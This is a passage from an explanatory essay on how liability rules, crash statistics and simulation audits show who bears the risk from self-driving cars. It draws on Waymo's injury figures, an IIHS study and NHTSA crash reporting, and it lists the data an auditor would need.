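Cases about driver assistance raise a different question because a human is still supposed to supervise the car. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, over a fatal 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot system. The jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. The verdict is therefore of little use in predicting liability for a vehicle with no driver to share the blame.

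### Would liability alone distribute risk fairly?

The case for relying on liability is that a company that pays for injuries has a reason to prevent them, without a regulator having to choose any weights. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed reasonable care as an inequality in 1947. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and:

B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Strict liability can produce the same incentive, because a company saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. Under negligence, victims bear the cost of the remaining injuries when the company was careful enough, whereas under strict liability the company does.

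Both systems depend on the value of L. In the earlier school example, slowing from 25 to 17 mph delayed road users by a total of about 22 years for each child's death prevented, if a child stepped out once in a million passes. At €20 an hour, that delay is worth about €3.9 million. A court that valued the child's life at more than this would expect the car to slow down. But a child has no dependants and no earnings, so under German rules the damages for the death might come to only €50,000 (an invented figure). A company that compared the value of the delay with its payouts alone would slow down only where a child stepped out at least once in about 13,000 passes. Counting injuries to children who survive would narrow the gap, but liability can still undervalue the people whom most drivers would try hardest to protect.

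The company doesn't pay every cost of a collision. A cyclist in an American state who can't prove negligence or a defect may have to pay their own medical bills. In Germany, someone who doesn't report the accident within two months of learning about the damage and who is liable for it can lose their claim under the *Road Traffic Act*. Parents who give up work to care for an injured child may recover only part of what they lose. If cyclists and pedestrians have more trouble recovering their losses than other drivers and their insurers do, a company that considers only its payouts will give cyclists and pedestrians too little protection.

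Secret settlements also weaken the incentive, because other companies can't learn from them which manoeuvres courts would reject. The EU directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, but it doesn't require the parties to publish settlements. Regulators could require companies to report the manoeuvre, the type of road user and the amount paid for each settlement, without naming the victim.

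Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance deals with many of these problems. It is the better system for the cyclist in the jaywalker case, who can get compensation without having to explain how the vehicle's neural network works. It does much less to distribute risk fairly, because compensation is based on what each victim lost, including income, so payouts tend to be smaller for people who earn less.

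## Measuring who bears the risk

A company can intend to protect cyclists and still build a planner that doesn't. An auditor can check by counting injuries on the road and by comparing planner settings in simulation. Injuries on the road are so rare that it takes billions of miles of driving to detect the effect of changing a single weight in the planner. Simulation is faster, but it only estimates injuries.

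### Waymo's injury record

Waymo (2026) announced safety figures on 24 September covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. On this measure, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone.

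| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |

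The ranges are calculated from the counts, with the human figures taken as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. One more injured motorcyclist would cut that group's reduction from 82% to about 79%. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 84% for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and a two-point change in three months means very little. The ranges for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also overlap, so the data don't show which group gained most.

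The table has no row for passengers because the federal crash reports that Waymo uses give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt. Airbag deployment is the nearest substitute. Airbags went off in Waymo's own cars 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 for human-driven cars, a reduction of 95%. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were 82% less frequent for Waymo, at 0.29 per million miles compared with 1.61. Subtracting the own-car rate from the any-vehicle rate leaves crashes in which airbags went off only in someone else's vehicle, and Waymo's rate for these was roughly half the human rate.

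Waymo's passengers seem to have gained more than people in other vehicles. Many of these crashes probably involved a driver who ran into the back of a Waymo car, which tends to set off the airbags in the car behind. The difference therefore isn't evidence that the planner shifted risk onto people in other vehicles.

### Why a lower total isn't enough

In an invented example, human drivers in a city injure 1,000 people a year, and either of two planners could drive the same miles.

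| People injured per year | Human drivers | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| People in cars | 800 | 80 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | **180** | 200 |

Both planners are safer than human drivers for every group, and planner A injures the fewest people overall. But planner A cuts injuries by 90% for people in cars and only 20% for cyclists, so cyclists' share of all injuries rises from 10% to 44%. Planner B injures 50 fewer cyclists than planner A but 70 more people in cars. A regulator who compared only total injuries would choose planner A and miss this tradeoff.

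Waymo's record doesn't look like planner A's. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists account for about 20% of the injury crashes expected with human drivers and 13% of those Waymo's cars had. But we can't tell from a comparison with human drivers whether different weights in the same planner would have protected cyclists better while adding little risk for anyone else.

### The choice of comparison group

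The figures for human drivers come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the human injury figures by about 1.5. Without this correction, the reduction for cyclists would be about 80% instead of 86%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between places. It may also differ between road users. If police hear about most injured pedestrians but few drivers with minor injuries, a single correction overstates the reduction for pedestrians and understates it for people in cars.

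Waymo corrects its crash figures for human drivers to account for unreported crashes, and adjusts them to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, makes neither adjustment. It uses whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figures include Oakland. Its rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's rate for human drivers is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably reflects the dense streets where Waymo's cars spend their time. Waymo's local figure is the fairer standard for its fleet, but it makes the result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment, so an auditor should rerun that adjustment from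 the data Waymo publishes.

Teoh and his colleagues covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Only five of these involved a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist:

| Who was involved | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers | 95% range |
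|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |

The cyclist result is consistent with a rate 62% lower than human drivers' and with one nearly four times as high. It doesn't contradict Waymo's 86% figure, which comes from five times as many miles and covers only crashes with injuries. The overall improvement is large and well supported, but it doesn't establish whether cyclists, one of the groups a regulator would worry about most, are safer.

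Both comparisons divide crashes by miles driven, which doesn't account for how often the cars met each kind of road user. If an AV passes half as many cyclists per mile as a human driver does, and each pass is equally dangerous, the AV's record will show a 50% reduction in cyclist crashes per mile. Time of day also affects whom the cars meet, but Waymo can't adjust for it because the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of human drivers'. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night, they meet fewer cyclists and more drunk drivers, which would make them look safer around cyclists and more dangerous around other cars.

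An automated vehicle detects nearly every cyclist it passes, so a company could publish cyclist injuries per million passes. The company could use this rate to compare cities or software releases, although no comparable figure exists for human drivers.

Some AVs crash with no one inside, which complicates comparisons of passenger risk. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed the more serious driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, including those involving other companies' vehicles. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes with a passenger in the AV, 14% of those without one, and 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven vehicles. Jang estimates that empty AVs account for about 42% of the difference in injuries between AVs and human-driven vehicles.

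Waymo answers that an empty car can still hurt people outside it, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. This is a reasonable defence of its overall claim, because the fall in airbag deployments is as large as the fall in injuries. But calculating a passenger's risk per trip would require the number of miles driven with passengers on board, which Teoh and colleagues note isn't available.

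### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Each report lists what the AV collided with and the most severe injury, but not who was at fault or which trajectories the planner rejected. Waymo also declines to publish who was at fault because it considers fault a legal question.

Outsiders have tried to determine fault from the written crash descriptions. *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, found that other drivers seemed mostly or entirely to blame for 37 of the 41 crashes that involved a driving mistake. In 24 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car that wasn't moving. The newsletter's later review of 78 crashes, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always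 too cautious, as when one stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

Fault is a poor guide to how risk is distributed. A planner that stops whenever it is unsure protects whoever may be in front but puts the people behind at greater risk, and the law will usually blame the driver who fails to stop in time. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the range for the second figure includes no reduction. Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking was causing such crashes and found none, since AVs hit from behind were stationary somewhat less often than human-driven vehicles hit from behind. That doesn't rule out abrupt braking as a cause, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit.

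The company also writes the crash description. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other, based only on the contact. The coded contact points showed that the AV struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model concluded this in only seven of those. Auditors should therefore rely on coded fields or sensor data where they exist.

The coded fields can also mislead. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for driverless crashes with no operator returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is a bad measure of severity because companies send a tow truck for any AV that can't resume driving. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the AV needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

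Some harm to cyclists may be missing from the comparison with human drivers. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so it doesn't count an injury to a cyclist who swerves to avoid the car and falls. The earlier newsletter review also found three crashes in which a passenger getting out opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter, and it reasonably didn't treat them as driving mistakes. But a measure of the service's effect on cyclists should include those three injuries, because the software chose where to stop.

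### How many miles it would take

Deaths would be the clearest measure, but they are rare. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving M miles without a death is e^(−rM). This chance is 5% when rM is about 3, which gives a simple rule for a fleet that has had no deaths:

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / M

To show a rate below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 250 million miles without a death. To show a rate below 0.2 for one group of road users, it must drive 1.5 billion miles without a death in that group.

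*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US rate as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. That average includes freeways and country roads. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The second figure is higher partly because it counts each vehicle in a crash separately, so one death can count twice.

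| Rate to beat, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no fatal event | Miles needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (vehicles in fatal crashes, Waymo's cities) | 136 million | 216 million |
| 1.34 (US deaths, 2022) | 224 million | 354 million |
| 1.2 | 250 million | 395 million |
| 0.2 (one group of road users) | 1.5 billion | 2.4 billion |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with a one in three chance of having none, so finding none proved little. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately.

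These distances are minimums. A fleet with a true rate of 0.6, half the 1.2 it has to beat, has only a 22% chance of completing 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's published totals also combine every software release, so they don't give a rate for the current release.

Injuries are more common, but still too rare to use for tuning a planner. Nine cyclist crashes in 271 million miles is a rate of 3.3 per 100 million. If a new setting halved that rate, Waymo would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles with each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the combined mileage would take nearly 14 years.

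### Replaying the same scenes

In simulation, an auditor can test a planner at two settings in identical traffic, so any difference in the results comes from the planner. A useful test has five steps.

1. **Choose the scenes.** Most should be ordinary driving, in the proportions in which the fleet meets it, since small shifts in risk accumulate there. Dangerous scenes are worth adding, but each should count only as much as its estimated frequency on the road.
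2. **Change one weight and replay.** Keep the road, the other people's intentions and the sensor errors the same, but let other road users react to the AV. The Munich and 2026 simulations described earlier lacked such reactions. For a learned planner with no weights to edit, the company can retrain it with a different reward or compare two releases.
3. **Add up the risk for each group.** Include passengers, people hit in a second collision and cyclists who fall without being touched. Record the delay too, because a setting may protect everyone simply by driving more slowly.
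4. **Score the results with a different harm model.** Leave the planner alone and change only the curves that convert a collision into an injury. Otherwise the planner is marked by the same formula that it was built to minimise.
5. **Compare the predictions with real injuries.** Simulate the weights that the fleet actually used and check the result for each group against its record.

The table gives an invented result for a planner whose engineers double the weight on cyclists' risk.

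| Serious injuries per 100 million miles | Current weights | Cyclists' weight doubled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 2.0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Pedestrians | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Cyclists | 4.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| People in other vehicles | 10.0 | 10.8 | +0.8 |
| Total | 19.0 | 18.6 | −0.4 |

The company could report that the change protects cyclists and reduces injuries overall. But if the harm model overstates cyclists' injuries by half, the true change for cyclists is −1.0 and total injuries rise by 0.1. Cyclists still gain and people in vehicles still lose, so the auditor can trust the direction of the shift. Whether total injuries fall depends on the harm curve, so the company shouldn't claim that they do without better injury data.

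Real injuries provide only a weak check on a simulator. Nine cyclist crashes are consistent with any prediction from about 4 to 17, so a simulator could be wrong by a factor of nearly two without anyone noticing. Ordinary driving provides a more precise test, because a fleet passes cyclists often enough for an auditor to measure how much room it leaves, how fast it goes and how often it brakes hard. If the simulated cars leave 1.5 metres where the real ones leave 1.2, the estimated risk to cyclists is too low, and the auditor can find this out before anyone is hurt.

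### What an auditor would need

To carry out these tests, an auditor would need the following from the company:

- miles by month, place, hour and software release, with and without passengers
- the number of cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists that the cars met, with distances and speeds
- for each crash, every injured person's role and severity, including people the car didn't touch
- sensor data, forecasts and candidate trajectories with their scores, from crashes and from a random sample of ordinary driving
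- the weights or training rewards, with a record of when and why they changed
- the simulator and harm model, in a form that the auditor can run.

The random sample matters because the auditor can't detect a habit of passing cyclists closely from crashes alone. The company could let the auditor work on its premises to keep the weights secret. The trait audit described earlier could use the same simulator.

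In the US, companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other companies publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, either overall or for each group of road users. NHTSA can demand more data in an investigation, as it did when it asked for the car's planned paths after the Santa Monica collision, but by then someone has usually been hurt. German authorities, by contrast, can request access to software during the approval process.

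NHTSA changed its order in June 2025, raising the damage thresholds for reports closer to those for human drivers. This should spare researchers from sorting through hundreds of reports of minor damage, which made up much of the IIHS team's work. Waymo (2025) records the change in the notes to its data. The new form also left out the postcode of each crash until NHTSA restored it in September. This omission made it harder to compare AVs with human drivers on the same streets.

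Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month by location, separating driverless from supervised driving. They also want a single record for each crash, the same injury scale that US police use, and a ban on redacting entire crash descriptions. These changes would make crash rates much quicker to calculate. NHTSA would also have to ask who was hurt in order to divide the injuries among passengers, cyclists and people in other cars.
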